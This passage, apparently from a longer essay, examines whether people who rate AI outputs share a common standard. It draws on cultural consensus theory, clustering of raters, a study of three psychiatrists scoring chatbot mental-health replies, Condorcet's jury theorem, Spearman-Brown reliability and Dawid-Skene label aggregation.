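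Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Estimates of the students' knowledge, made without the correct answers, correlated at 0.93 with estimates based on their actual scores. The inferred answer key was right on 39 questions. It wrongly marked as true the statement that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, because most of the students thought so and the method had no way to detect a mistake that the majority shared.

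Researchers can test whether raters share a single answer key. If they do, the correlations between raters should contain one dominant factor on which every rater has a positive loading, and the remaining factors should be small and shrink gradually. Romney and colleagues ran this test on two sets of judgments about 27 diseases from an urban area of Guatemala. The table shows the share of variance that the first four factors accounted for.

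| Question about each disease | First factor | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it contagious? | 69% | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Does it need a hot or a cold medicine? | 23% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The 24 people who judged contagion clearly shared an answer key. All of them said that measles was contagious and that arthritis wasn't. For hot and cold medicines, the first two factors were almost equal, and 11 of the 23 people had negative values on the first. Romney and colleagues analysed the other 12 separately in case there were two schools of thought, but those 12 didn't share a key either. The researchers concluded that people in this sample had no coherent set of shared beliefs about which diseases need hot or cold medicines.

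People who rate AI outputs may also lack a common standard without forming groups that each have one. Dividing them into groups would then suggest shared standards that don't exist. Romney and colleagues say that their theory applies to shared beliefs and that preferences would need a different model. Ratings of chatbot replies usually involve both beliefs and preferences.

The test can also miss schools that have a lot in common. In the example of ideas and grammar, the second factor, at 2.9, was much larger than the third, at 0.39, which is the evidence for two schools. But all 20 raters were positive on the first factor, and it was 3.5 times as large as the second. Someone who checked only those last two facts might conclude that a single standard was enough.

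### Several answer keys

Anders and Batchelder extended the theory to groups with different answer keys in 2012, starting with true-or-false questions. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, did the same for answers on a continuous scale. Their model gives each person one key. It also estimates how severely people score, how much of the scale they use, and how closely they follow their group's key. The correlation between two people's answers is then a product of three correlations:

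$$\rho(X_i, X_j) = \rho(X_i, T_i)\,\rho(X_j, T_j)\,\rho(T_i, T_j)$$

If two people's answers each correlate at 0.8 with the same answer key, their answers correlate with each other at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8). If they follow different keys that correlate at 0.5, that figure falls to 0.32 (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8). A single factor can explain the whole table of correlations when everyone follows one key, but several keys produce several factors.

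The researcher chooses the number of keys before fitting the model. To help choose it, Anders and colleagues look for the point where the eigenvalues drop sharply. When they simulated 45 people who followed three different keys, the first three eigenvalues were large and the fourth was much smaller. After fitting the model, they check whether data it generates have the same pattern of factors as the real data.

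These models treat every question separately, so they can't use a group's answer on one item to predict its answer on a similar one. That makes them hard to use when each person has rated only a few things. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) addresses this with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent words, sentences or images. Each group has a set of weights, rather than a separate answer for every item, and the weights turn an item's embedding into the group's answer. The number of groups doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

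Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on judgments of risks, healthy food, leadership, faces and humour. It predicted the degree of consensus better than the earlier theory, worked with sparse data, and generalised to items that nobody had rated. For chatbot replies, a similar model could in principle group two people who both like brief answers even if they never rated the same reply. But it could group raters only by qualities that the embeddings capture. An embedding may represent a reply's topic and tone well but contain little information about whether a calculation in it is correct. Raters who check calculations would then be hard to distinguish from those who don't.

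### Clustering raters to train models

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, used groups of raters to train AI systems on subjective tasks. They studied 40 datasets in 18 languages, in which people had labeled texts for sentiment, emotion or hate speech. They wanted to avoid training a separate model for each person, which is expensive and works badly for people who labeled only a few texts.

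One method measures agreement between each pair of raters on the texts both labeled, using kappa for most tasks, and then clusters raters who tend to agree. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, it sorted 11 people into clusters of three, three and five. Each cluster's majority label becomes a target for training. After training, the method combines the predictions for the clusters by majority vote.

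Clustering requires more raters in total than labels per text, and only 15 of the datasets met this condition. The simplest version trained a separate model on each cluster's labels, and it did better than training on majority labels in most of these datasets. On Nigerian Pidgin, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives equal weight to each category, rose from 23.5 out of 100 with majority labels to 51.4 with clusters. Training a separate model for each rater gave only 24.0.

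This is evidence that clustering can be useful, but it doesn't show that the raters in a cluster share a standard. Belay and colleagues scored every method by how well it predicted the majority label, which contains no information about what a minority group believed. They also attribute part of the improvement to the amount of training data. One Nigerian Pidgin rater had labeled 7,982 texts and another only 676, so combining raters gave the models more examples to learn from. Clusters could help in this way even if their members didn't share a standard.

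The number of clusters was also chosen for practical reasons. The method sets it to the minimum number of labels per text, with a preference for odd numbers to avoid ties, which gave three clusters in 14 of the 15 datasets and five in the other. This is a sensible way to make the voting work, but the number of labels a project collects per text doesn't determine how many different standards its raters hold.

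### Checking whether the groups are real

Most collections of AI ratings contain too little overlap to compare raters directly. If NVIDIA had assigned four of HelpSteer3's 6,400 raters at random to each comparison, only about one pair of raters in 85 would have had a comparison in common. In practice, people who work in the same language or speciality would overlap more, but many pairs would still have no comparisons in common. Belay and colleagues list raters with no shared items as an open problem.

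Even when raters have some items in common, there may be too few to measure agreement reliably. Two people who share five items may agree on all of them by luck, and a clustering program will treat them as very similar unless it accounts for the number of shared items. The DICES safety conversations are much better suited to this analysis because every rater judged all of them. A developer could get some of the same benefit by giving every rater a common set of items in addition to their usual work.

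A clustering program produces groups even when no real ones exist. A useful check is to split the items randomly into two halves, cluster the raters separately on each half, and see whether the same people end up together. If they don't, the groups probably depend on which items happened to be in each half. If they do, that is better evidence for the groups, but it shows only that the raters differ in a stable way.

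To learn what the difference is, researchers need evidence from outside the labels, such as the comments on the freshmen's essays or the instructions in the greeble experiment. A stable group may share a shortcut instead of a standard. For example, people who value detail and people who pick the longer chatbot reply without reading it could look like one group, since both would usually choose the same reply. A developer could separate them by padding some replies with repeated sentences, which add length but no detail. Raters who value detail should then stop choosing the longer reply.

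## Three psychiatrists rating chatbot replies on mental health

Interviews can also help explain why raters disagree. Jafari and colleagues used both interviews and reliability statistics to study how three psychiatrists rated chatbot replies about mental health. Because mistakes in this field can be fatal and its experts share years of training, the researchers reasoned that if expert labels were reliable for any high-stakes subject, they should be reliable for this one.

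### How the study worked

The researchers wrote 90 messages that a distressed person might send to a chatbot. They designed the messages around ways a bad reply could do harm, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, going along with a delusion or punishing behaviour typical of ADHD. They also varied how serious the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. In one message about alcohol, the user only hints at an after-work routine that has become more elaborate. In another, the user admits to drinking far more than before and says their wife keeps asking whether they are becoming an alcoholic. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages, producing 360 replies.

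The psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a rubric that described each score in words. Two safety factors covered how serious any harm would be and how likely it was. The other six covered quality, including empathy, correctness, and whether the chatbot made its limits clear. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples from outside the study. They then worked independently, without knowing which model had written each reply. Afterwards, each gave a 45- to 60-minute interview about how they had made their decisions.

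### How far the psychiatrists agreed

The table shows the average score that each psychiatrist (A, B and C) gave on each factor, with two measures of agreement.

| Factor | A | B | C | ICC(2,1) | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Seriousness of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
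| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

The reliability of one psychiatrist's score, ICC(2,1), was below 0.30 on every factor. Anything under 0.40 is poor by a common guideline. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56. A psychiatrist's score was only about half a point from the average of the three, so these figures may be low partly because the replies hardly differed in quality.

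Disagreement was greatest for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where scores lay 0.60 points from the average. Self-harm and delusions followed at 0.57 and 0.56, and ADHD was lowest at 0.46. Jafari and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive a chatbot should be in a crisis. The 0.14-point difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant (p = 0.022), but it is small, and chance alone would produce some gap between topics at opposite ends of the ranking.

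### Which way the harm scales run

The paper is inconsistent about which end of its two harm scales means more harm. In the results section, a higher score means more harm, which would make C the psychiatrist who saw the most danger. But in the rubric the psychiatrists had on screen, a 5 means no foreseeable harm and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely.

The psychiatrists almost certainly followed the rubric. If 5 had meant the greatest harm, all three would have considered the typical reply seriously dangerous, including A, who gave the replies high marks for nearly everything else. C also told the interviewers that the harm was often a missed opportunity to direct someone to appropriate help, which fits the rubric better than a reversed scale.

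C was therefore the most lenient of the three on harm, although the strictest on boundaries and empathy. This undermines Jafari and colleagues' argument that C's scores reflect a coherent outlook, in which chatbot replies are both more harmful and less helpful than the other psychiatrists thought. The corrected scores are also coherent, because a reply can be harmless and still inadequate, but they reflect a different outlook.

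### A difference in severity or in order

Jafari and colleagues pay most attention to boundaries, the factor with the lowest agreement. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, or 92%. They add that C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4. This is only weak evidence of a clash over those particular replies, because C also gave a 2 to 89% of the replies to which A gave some other score.

The negative alpha is also weaker evidence than it looks for the paper's claim that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. If one rater scores more severely than another, alpha falls, and it can be negative even when they rank the replies identically. Suppose one rater gives four replies 5, 5, 4 and 4, and another gives them 3, 3, 2 and 2. Their rankings are the same, but alpha is −0.40.

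The ICC for boundaries is low but positive (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.123). It would have been negative if the psychiatrists had mostly ranked the replies in opposite orders. Their average scores of 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13 suggest instead that they differed greatly in severity. This difference accounts for about 70% of the variance in boundaries scores, according to a rough calculation from these averages, the ICC and alpha. Without the difference, the ICC would be about 0.3, close to the figure for active listening, where the psychiatrists were about equally strict.

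Jafari and colleagues also compared each psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries. The correlation between the two was 0.90 for B, 0.40 for A and 0.05 for C, which the researchers take as evidence that the psychiatrists understood the factors differently. C's low correlation is unsurprising, because scores that hardly vary can't closely track another set of scores. A halo effect could explain B's high correlation.

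### What the interviews add

Each psychiatrist described a different priority. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided active harm. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make the user close the chat. C emphasised cultural context, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

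C also explained the 2s, saying that they gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded users "that they were AI" and not a professional. C was surprised that so few replies did. A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy.

No one could have identified this rule from the scores alone. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) describes a plan to exclude raters whose scores barely vary, because they may not be paying attention. The precaution is reasonable, but a similar filter on C's boundaries scores could have removed labels that followed a clear rule.

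C's different definition of the task looked like greater severity because hardly any replies contained the reminder, so the rule lowered C's scores almost uniformly. If half the replies had contained it, C would probably have scored those replies high and the rest low, producing a rater-by-item interaction. An apparent difference in severity can therefore come from a different task definition when the replies are too similar to tell the two apart.

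Jafari and colleagues consider the dispute over boundaries a conflict of values that better measurement can't resolve. C's reasons partly support this view. C argued that the risk depends partly on how isolated users are and whom they can consult, and that a chatbot lacks this information. But the rubric also left room for disagreement. It defines a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans" and a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role, with a recommendation of professional care when needed. A reply that recommends a doctor and doesn't overstep, but never mentions that it comes from an AI, fits neither description. C gave more weight to the missing disclaimer, and A to the recommendation. A clearer rubric might have brought their scores much closer without changing either psychiatrist's views.

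Asking about the two parts separately could make the rubric clearer. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), pairs of raters judged 200 AI replies to questions about mental health treatment. They agreed on 93% of replies about whether the model said it was not a doctor (alpha = 0.79), but on only 77% about whether it encouraged the user to consult a professional (alpha = 0.39). The first question covers most of what C was looking for, while the second is closer to A's standard and leaves more to judgment. Someone would still have to decide how much a missing disclaimer should matter.

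### What three psychiatrists can establish

The interviews took place after the rating, so the psychiatrists' accounts need checking against their scores. C's rule can be checked because it is specific and the researchers released the replies and scores. If C followed the rule, the replies that contain the reminder should be the ones C scored above 2. The broader priorities are harder to test and fit the scores only loosely, since A put preventing harm first but B gave the lowest scores on both harm factors.

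Three psychiatrists are too few to tell whether these priorities caused the differences in scores. The psychiatrists also differed in experience, from four to thirteen years, and in whether they treated children, adults or both. All three trained in the United States. Three other psychiatrists might have produced quite different figures, and if the confidence intervals come from resampling the replies, as is usual, they don't reflect the uncertainty from the choice of raters.

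Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that other researchers need to repeat it with more experts. The result shows that qualified experts can disagree substantially even when they share a rubric and a training session, and that at least one of them can be following a consistent rule. It doesn't show how common each priority is among psychiatrists or how much of the disagreement on the other seven factors comes from stable definitions.

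Answering that last question would require repeat ratings. The study had none, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't measure how consistent each psychiatrist was. C's boundaries scores offer some evidence of consistency, because someone who gives the same score 332 times out of 360 is unlikely to be scoring at random. There is no comparable evidence for factors such as empathy.

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) did collect some repeat ratings for *CQA-Eval*. Six physicians rated answers to patients' medical questions, then rated six of those answers again at the end of the study. When they judged whole answers, they gave the same verdict 97% of the time on correctness and 86% on relevance, but only 47% on whether the answer communicated risks. Different physicians also agreed least about risk communication. With so few repeats, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest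 that low agreement between experts can come partly from unstable individual judgments. The same could be true of some of the psychiatrists' scores.

### What other expert panels found

Some panels have agreed much better. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations about mental health, most of them involving suicide risk. Three of the six rated each conversation on five dimensions, and the alpha across all five was 0.77. The most comparable figure for the three psychiatrists, which combines all eight factors, is 0.147.

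Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items, and fixed rules converted their answers into ratings. Under the rubric, failing to disclose AI status counted as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, which settled the question that divided A and C. The clinicians also received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. The quality of the conversations varied widely, with 24% of ratings in the most harmful category and 31% in the best, which makes a high alpha easier to reach. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, and Bentley and colleagues warn that a shared company culture may have increased their agreement.

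Even so, the clinicians sometimes disagreed sharply. Their most common disagreement was between the best category and the most harmful one, partly because the rules let a single item move a conversation from one to the other.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reports that six clinicians rating transcripts of high-risk conversations gave exactly the same answer on 89.4% of comparisons, and on 89.1% for autonomy and boundaries. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they can't be compared directly with an alpha or an ICC. Two raters who each pass 95% of replies at random will agree about 90% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 65.7%, when the clinicians judged how severe a user's suicide risk was. That fits the psychiatrists' difficulty with suicide, although the clinicians were judging the user's risk rather than the quality of the reply.

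For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health situations. The experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. These figures are again not corrected for chance.

Other panels did about as badly as the three psychiatrists. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 15 experts rated simulated counselling sessions in Japanese, with ICC(2,1) values between 0.03 and 0.26. In *MedHELM* (2025), clinicians scored AI answers to medical tasks, and the researchers adjusted for how harshly each clinician scored before measuring agreement. The ICC was 0.43 for the average of two clinicians, or roughly 0.27 for one. Agreement within a panel can also depend on the quality being rated. In *What Users Cannot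 See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from AI models and reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 on "Soothe" but only 0.40 on "Endorse".

The largest of these datasets is HealthBench, in which physicians judged whether AI replies to health questions met specific criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed almost 61,000 of these yes-or-no judgments, made by 186 physicians, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but differences in their severity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in labels. The psychiatrists' large difference in severity on boundaries may therefore be unusual, or raters may differ less in severity when the criteria are specific.

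The criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variance, and 81.8% was unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas describe the unexplained variance as a mixture of pattern noise and occasion noise. This overstates the disagreement because their model has no term for the quality of each reply, so the unexplained variance also includes real differences between replies. A rough calculation from the rate of disagreement suggests that these differences make up about a quarter of it.

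Missing context or an unclear request from the user is one likely cause of disagreement. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 28.0% of such cases, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. This fits B's comment in the interviews that each rater has to imagine the person receiving the reply and may imagine someone different. But missing context and unclear requests explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying more context would probably remove only some of it.

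### Whether more calibration would help

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would solve the problem, for three reasons. The psychiatrists had already discussed the scales for 90 minutes, and longer discussion might make them conform to the group rather than use their own professional judgment. The interviews suggested that they disagreed about good care, not about the instructions, so to reach agreement, one of them would have to give up a defensible view. Finally, B said "There's no blood test for a good response," and discussion can reveal a correct answer only if there is one.

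These reasons cast more doubt on what further calibration would achieve than on whether it would raise agreement. The researchers concede that it might address some of the differences. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) describes a project that spent 40 hours on expert calibration and 15 on training reviewers. The six reviewers it retained reached kappas of 0.62 to 0.72 on AI replies. Selecting reviewers may have contributed to this agreement, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much the training contributed. But together with the results of Bentley and colleagues, these kappas suggest that low agreement on mental health replies isn't inevitable.

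But higher agreement isn't always an improvement. If the goal is to learn what psychiatrists consider good care, training A to score like C would hide their disagreement about it. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbot safety for adolescents, reports that its clinicians concluded in calibration sessions that the "ground truth of clinical safety" can be quite subjective, and tried to agree on standards they could work with.

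## What the average of several definitions measures

Developers usually average their raters' labels whether or not the raters share a definition. The argument for averaging is old and, within its limits, very strong. In 1906, the scientist Francis Galton found a competition at a cattle fair to guess what an ox would weigh once slaughtered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the middle guess was within 0.8% of the actual weight, far better than people did individually.

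The visitors were all trying to estimate the same weight. If half of them had thought they were supposed to guess the weight of the live animal, the middle guess would probably have fallen between that weight and the correct one, and a bigger crowd wouldn't have helped.

### When averaging removes errors

Suppose a developer draws k raters independently from a large pool and averages their scores for one item. The expected squared error of that average is

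$$E\big[(\bar{x} - T)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

Here x̄ is the average of the k scores and T is the target. The bias b is the difference between the whole pool's average and the target, and σ² is the variance of individual scores around the pool's average. Adding raters shrinks only the last term. Suppose the target for a reply is 4, the pool's average is 4.5, and the variance is 1. The expected squared error is 1.25 with one rater, 0.35 with ten and 0.26 with a hundred, and it never falls below 0.25.

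The variance includes all differences between raters, including severity and definitions as well as noise. Averaging cancels these differences out, but the result is the mean of the pool, which equals the target only if the bias is zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this condition both essential and suspicious.

Independence is also hard to achieve. Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they share a language, a set of concepts or a misleading piece of evidence, such as a badly chosen example in the rating guidelines. If the errors of any two raters correlate at 0.2, the variance of the average can't fall below a fifth of a single rater's variance.

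### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published a similar result for votes in 1785. Suppose one of two options is correct, and each voter independently picks it with the same probability, which is above one half. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that the majority is right rises and approaches 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. This happens because the share of correct votes settles near 60% as the number of voters grows, so it rarely falls below half.

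The theorem assumes that everyone is answering the same question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that political questions are often ambiguous. For example, voters in a presidential election may be choosing the candidate who would best promote the public good or the one who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. The theorem can still apply once somebody has settled which question the votes should answer, but not before.

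Adding voters can make the result worse when most raters use a different definition from the one intended. Suppose a developer wants to know whether replies are accurate, but 60% of the raters think the question is about warmth. Each rater applies their own definition correctly 90% of the time. When a reply is warm but inaccurate, a randomly chosen rater has only a 42% chance of judging its accuracy correctly (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1). The majority is right 35% of the time with five raters, 21% with 25 and 5% with 101.

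The developer might not notice, because the two definitions lead to the same rating for replies that are both warm and accurate, and the majority is nearly always right about those. If most replies are like this, the labels will look good in a spot check.

### Two criteria and three replies

Scores can hide the same problem. Suppose three replies differ in accuracy and warmth, and each rater judges only one of these qualities.

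| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth | Average if 50% judge accuracy | Average if 70% judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Q | 1 | 5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| R | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

R wins when between 37.5% and 62.5% of the raters judge accuracy, even though neither group ranks it first. Above that range P wins, and below it Q wins. The winner changes with the mix of raters even though the replies and each rater's judgments stay the same, so whoever recruits the raters sets the definition, perhaps without knowing it.

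Most projects collect only a few labels per item, so the winner also depends on chance. If the developer draws three raters at random from an evenly divided pool and has them score all three replies, R cannot win, because at least two of the raters will share a criterion. R wins 77% of the time with 25 raters and 99% with 100. Larger panels give a more predictable result, but whether that result is right depends on the target.

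If the target is accuracy, Q should score 1, but its average is 3. Adding equal numbers of raters for each definition doesn't reduce this two-point error. If noise gives each rater's scores a variance of 1, a balanced panel of 1,000 has an expected squared error of 4.001 for Q, while one rater who judges accuracy has an expected squared error of 1. Subtracting a constant from every average wouldn't help either, because P's average is two points too low and R's is correct.

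Real disagreements can also remain even with many raters. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reports Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that people's disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings.

### Majority votes with different cut-offs

A majority vote is easier to interpret when raters use the same criterion and differ only in their cut-offs. Suppose three raters call a post hateful if its severity reaches 4, 6 and 8 respectively on a common scale. A post at 7 gets two votes for "hateful" and a post at 5 gets one. The majority always agrees with the middle rater, whose cut-off is 6, so the result follows a definition that one of the raters holds. But if the next post goes to three other raters, their middle cut-off may be different.

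*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looked for differences of this kind in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three raters labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the test set, raters disagreed about 950 posts, and 42.6% of these disagreements were only about whether the post was hateful or offensive.

The raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs of raters who split between "hateful" and "offensive", 58% highlighted sets of words that overlapped by more than half, and some highlighted exactly the same words. Muhumuza and colleagues see this as a sign of different thresholds. The overlap makes it unlikely that one rater missed the offensive words. But a rater choosing between the two labels almost at random could have highlighted the same slur, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule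 out noise with three raters per post.

They then trained a model on the majority labels. It matched those labels for 80% of the posts on which raters had been unanimous, but for only 58% of the others. Some drop was expected, because after a two-to-one vote the label may depend on which three people happened to see the post. More worryingly, when the model mislabeled a post that raters had split between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence was still 71%. The majority label for a disputed post looks the same as the label for a unanimous one, so the training data didn't show which posts were contested.

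### Reliability without validity

Adding raters does reliably improve one thing, which is how well the average would repeat. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability R_k of an average of k raters from r, the reliability of one:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If r is 0.269, about what the three psychiatrists reached for relevance and actionability, the average of about 25 raters has a reliability of 0.9. This means that if another 25 raters from the same pool scored the same items, their averages would correlate with the first panel's at about 0.9. That correlation doesn't show that either panel measured the target.

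Suppose that accuracy and warmth are unrelated across a large set of replies, and that half the raters judge accuracy while the other half judge warmth. In every rater's scores, 54% of the variance comes from the quality that rater judges and 46% is noise. Two raters' scores then correlate at 0.54 if they judge the same quality and at 0 if they don't, so the average correlation for randomly chosen pairs is about 0.27. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average score from 25 raters has a reliability of 0.9, even though the raters are judging two unrelated qualities.

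The average of those 25 raters correlates with accuracy at only 0.67. With unlimited raters, the correlation would rise to 0.71, because the average would then measure accuracy and warmth equally. A single rater's noisy judgment of accuracy correlates with it at 0.73, which is higher than the average of any number of raters split evenly between the two definitions would reach.

Reliability still matters because it limits how valid a measurement can be. If noise is unrelated to the target, the measurement's correlation with the target can't exceed the square root of its reliability. That limit is 0.52 when the reliability is 0.269 and 0.95 when it is 0.9.

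Agreement between raters, when used as evidence, has the same weakness. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that two raters who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly, even after correction for chance. In a real example they give, people marking names in a text tended to miss the same difficult ones, and these shared omissions counted as agreement.

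### Weighting raters by estimated accuracy

The developer can give more weight to more accurate raters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that for yes-or-no questions with independent voters, the best rule is a weighted vote in which more competent voters get more weight. Anyone who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because their answer is evidence for the opposite one.

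To use this rule, the developer has to estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing the right answers, as cultural consensus theory does. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already found a way to do this. They were working on patient records, where doctors' accounts of the same patient can differ. Their method is still a standard alternative to the majority vote, and in its usual form it has four steps:

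1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as an answer key. Calculate how common each category is, and how often each rater gives each label to items in each category.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item belongs to each category.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the results settle.

The third step uses Bayes' rule:

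$$P(\text{item } i \text{ is in category } c \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_c \prod_j \theta_j(y_{ij} \mid c)$$

Here π_c is how common category c is, and θ_j(y_ij | c) is the chance that rater j would give the label y_ij to an item in that category. The symbol ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the method overturns a majority. Category 1 contains 20% of items and category 2 contains 80%. Three raters label an item, and the method has already estimated how they behave.

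| | Says "1" when the truth is 1 | Says "1" when the truth is 2 | Label for this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | 2 |

For category 1, the product is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1, or 0.00975. For category 2, it is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.0768. After scaling, the probability of category 1 is only 11%, although two of the three raters chose it, partly because category 1 is rarer. But even if the categories were equally common, its probability would be 34%, because the third rater is more accurate than the other two.

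This works well when raters differ in skill, but when they differ in definition, it can treat a minority's definition as incompetence. Suppose seven raters say whether replies are accurate, three say whether they are warm, and nobody makes a mistake. A quarter of the replies are both accurate and warm, a quarter only accurate, a quarter only warm, and a quarter neither. The majority vote in step 1 matches accuracy every time. In step 2, the seven raters therefore look perfect, while the other three look as if they had tossed coins, because they said yes to half of the accurate replies and half of the inaccurate ones, so step 3 gives their labels no weight.

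If the target is accuracy, this is better than a plain average, which would have given the three warmth raters 30% of the influence. If the target is warmth, the method has discarded the only raters who measured it, and it reports the result with complete certainty. The same would happen with six accuracy raters and five warmth raters. If one of the six then switched to warmth, the method would instead treat the five remaining accuracy raters as if they were rating by coin toss.

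The problem arises because the model assumes that raters' errors are independent once an item's true category is known. The three warmth raters disagree with the majority on exactly the same replies, which is strong evidence that they share a standard, but the model has no term for a shared standard. Methods that estimate what each rater looks for, like the one Welinder and colleagues tried on photographs of ducks, can separate such raters from the others.

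*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) contains a real example of this problem. Three experienced radiologists checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. The second radiologist alone reported thickening in 59 men, the first alone in 23, and the third alone in 21. By the model's estimate, the second radiologist wrongly reported thickening in 3.5% of the men who didn't have it, and the other two each did so in about 1%.

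Walter and Irwig conclude that this radiologist was either less accurate or using a different diagnostic strategy, despite attempts to standardize what counted as abnormal. They add that the figures are also consistent with the other two making the same errors. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. With three raters and yes-or-no labels, the model has seven unknowns and the data provide seven independent counts, so none are left to test the model's assumptions. A fourth rater would leave six.

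*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model of raters but aims for rankings of AI systems that don't depend too much on who did the rating. It gives each reply partial credit according to the probabilities from step 3, instead of a single final label, and averages the credit for each system. The paper tests this on ratings of six AI models by 65 people, who were unanimous about only 16.6% of the replies. Leaving out some of the raters changed this ranking less than it changed the rankings from majority voting or Dawid and Skene's original method.

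A ranking that stays the same when raters drop out is reliable, but it may not be valid. Bonagiri and colleagues gave every reply in their simulations one true level of quality, so those tests don't cover raters who define quality differently. They warn that a stable ranking can still be biased, and that their method could "obscure genuine minority perspectives" where its assumptions don't hold.

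### Voting on criteria or on the verdict

Majority votes can give contradictory results even when all the raters share a definition. For example, the raters might all agree that a reply should pass only if it is both accurate and safe.

| | Is it accurate? | Is it safe? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

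Each rater is consistent, but a majority considers the reply accurate, a majority considers it safe, and a majority rejects it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The problem gets worse with more criteria. If a reply must meet three criteria, and a different fifth of the raters objects on each one, each criterion gets 80% of the votes, but only 40% of raters would accept the reply.

A developer therefore has to choose between voting on each criterion and voting on the verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is more likely to be correct depends roughly on whether people are better at judging the parts or the whole. The choice also affects which mistakes are likely. Suppose three raters judge each criterion independently and are right 80% of the time. Voting on the criteria passes an accurate, safe reply 80% of the time, compared with 70% for voting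 on the verdict. Voting on the verdict rejects an accurate but unsafe reply 93% of the time, compared with 91% for voting on the criteria.

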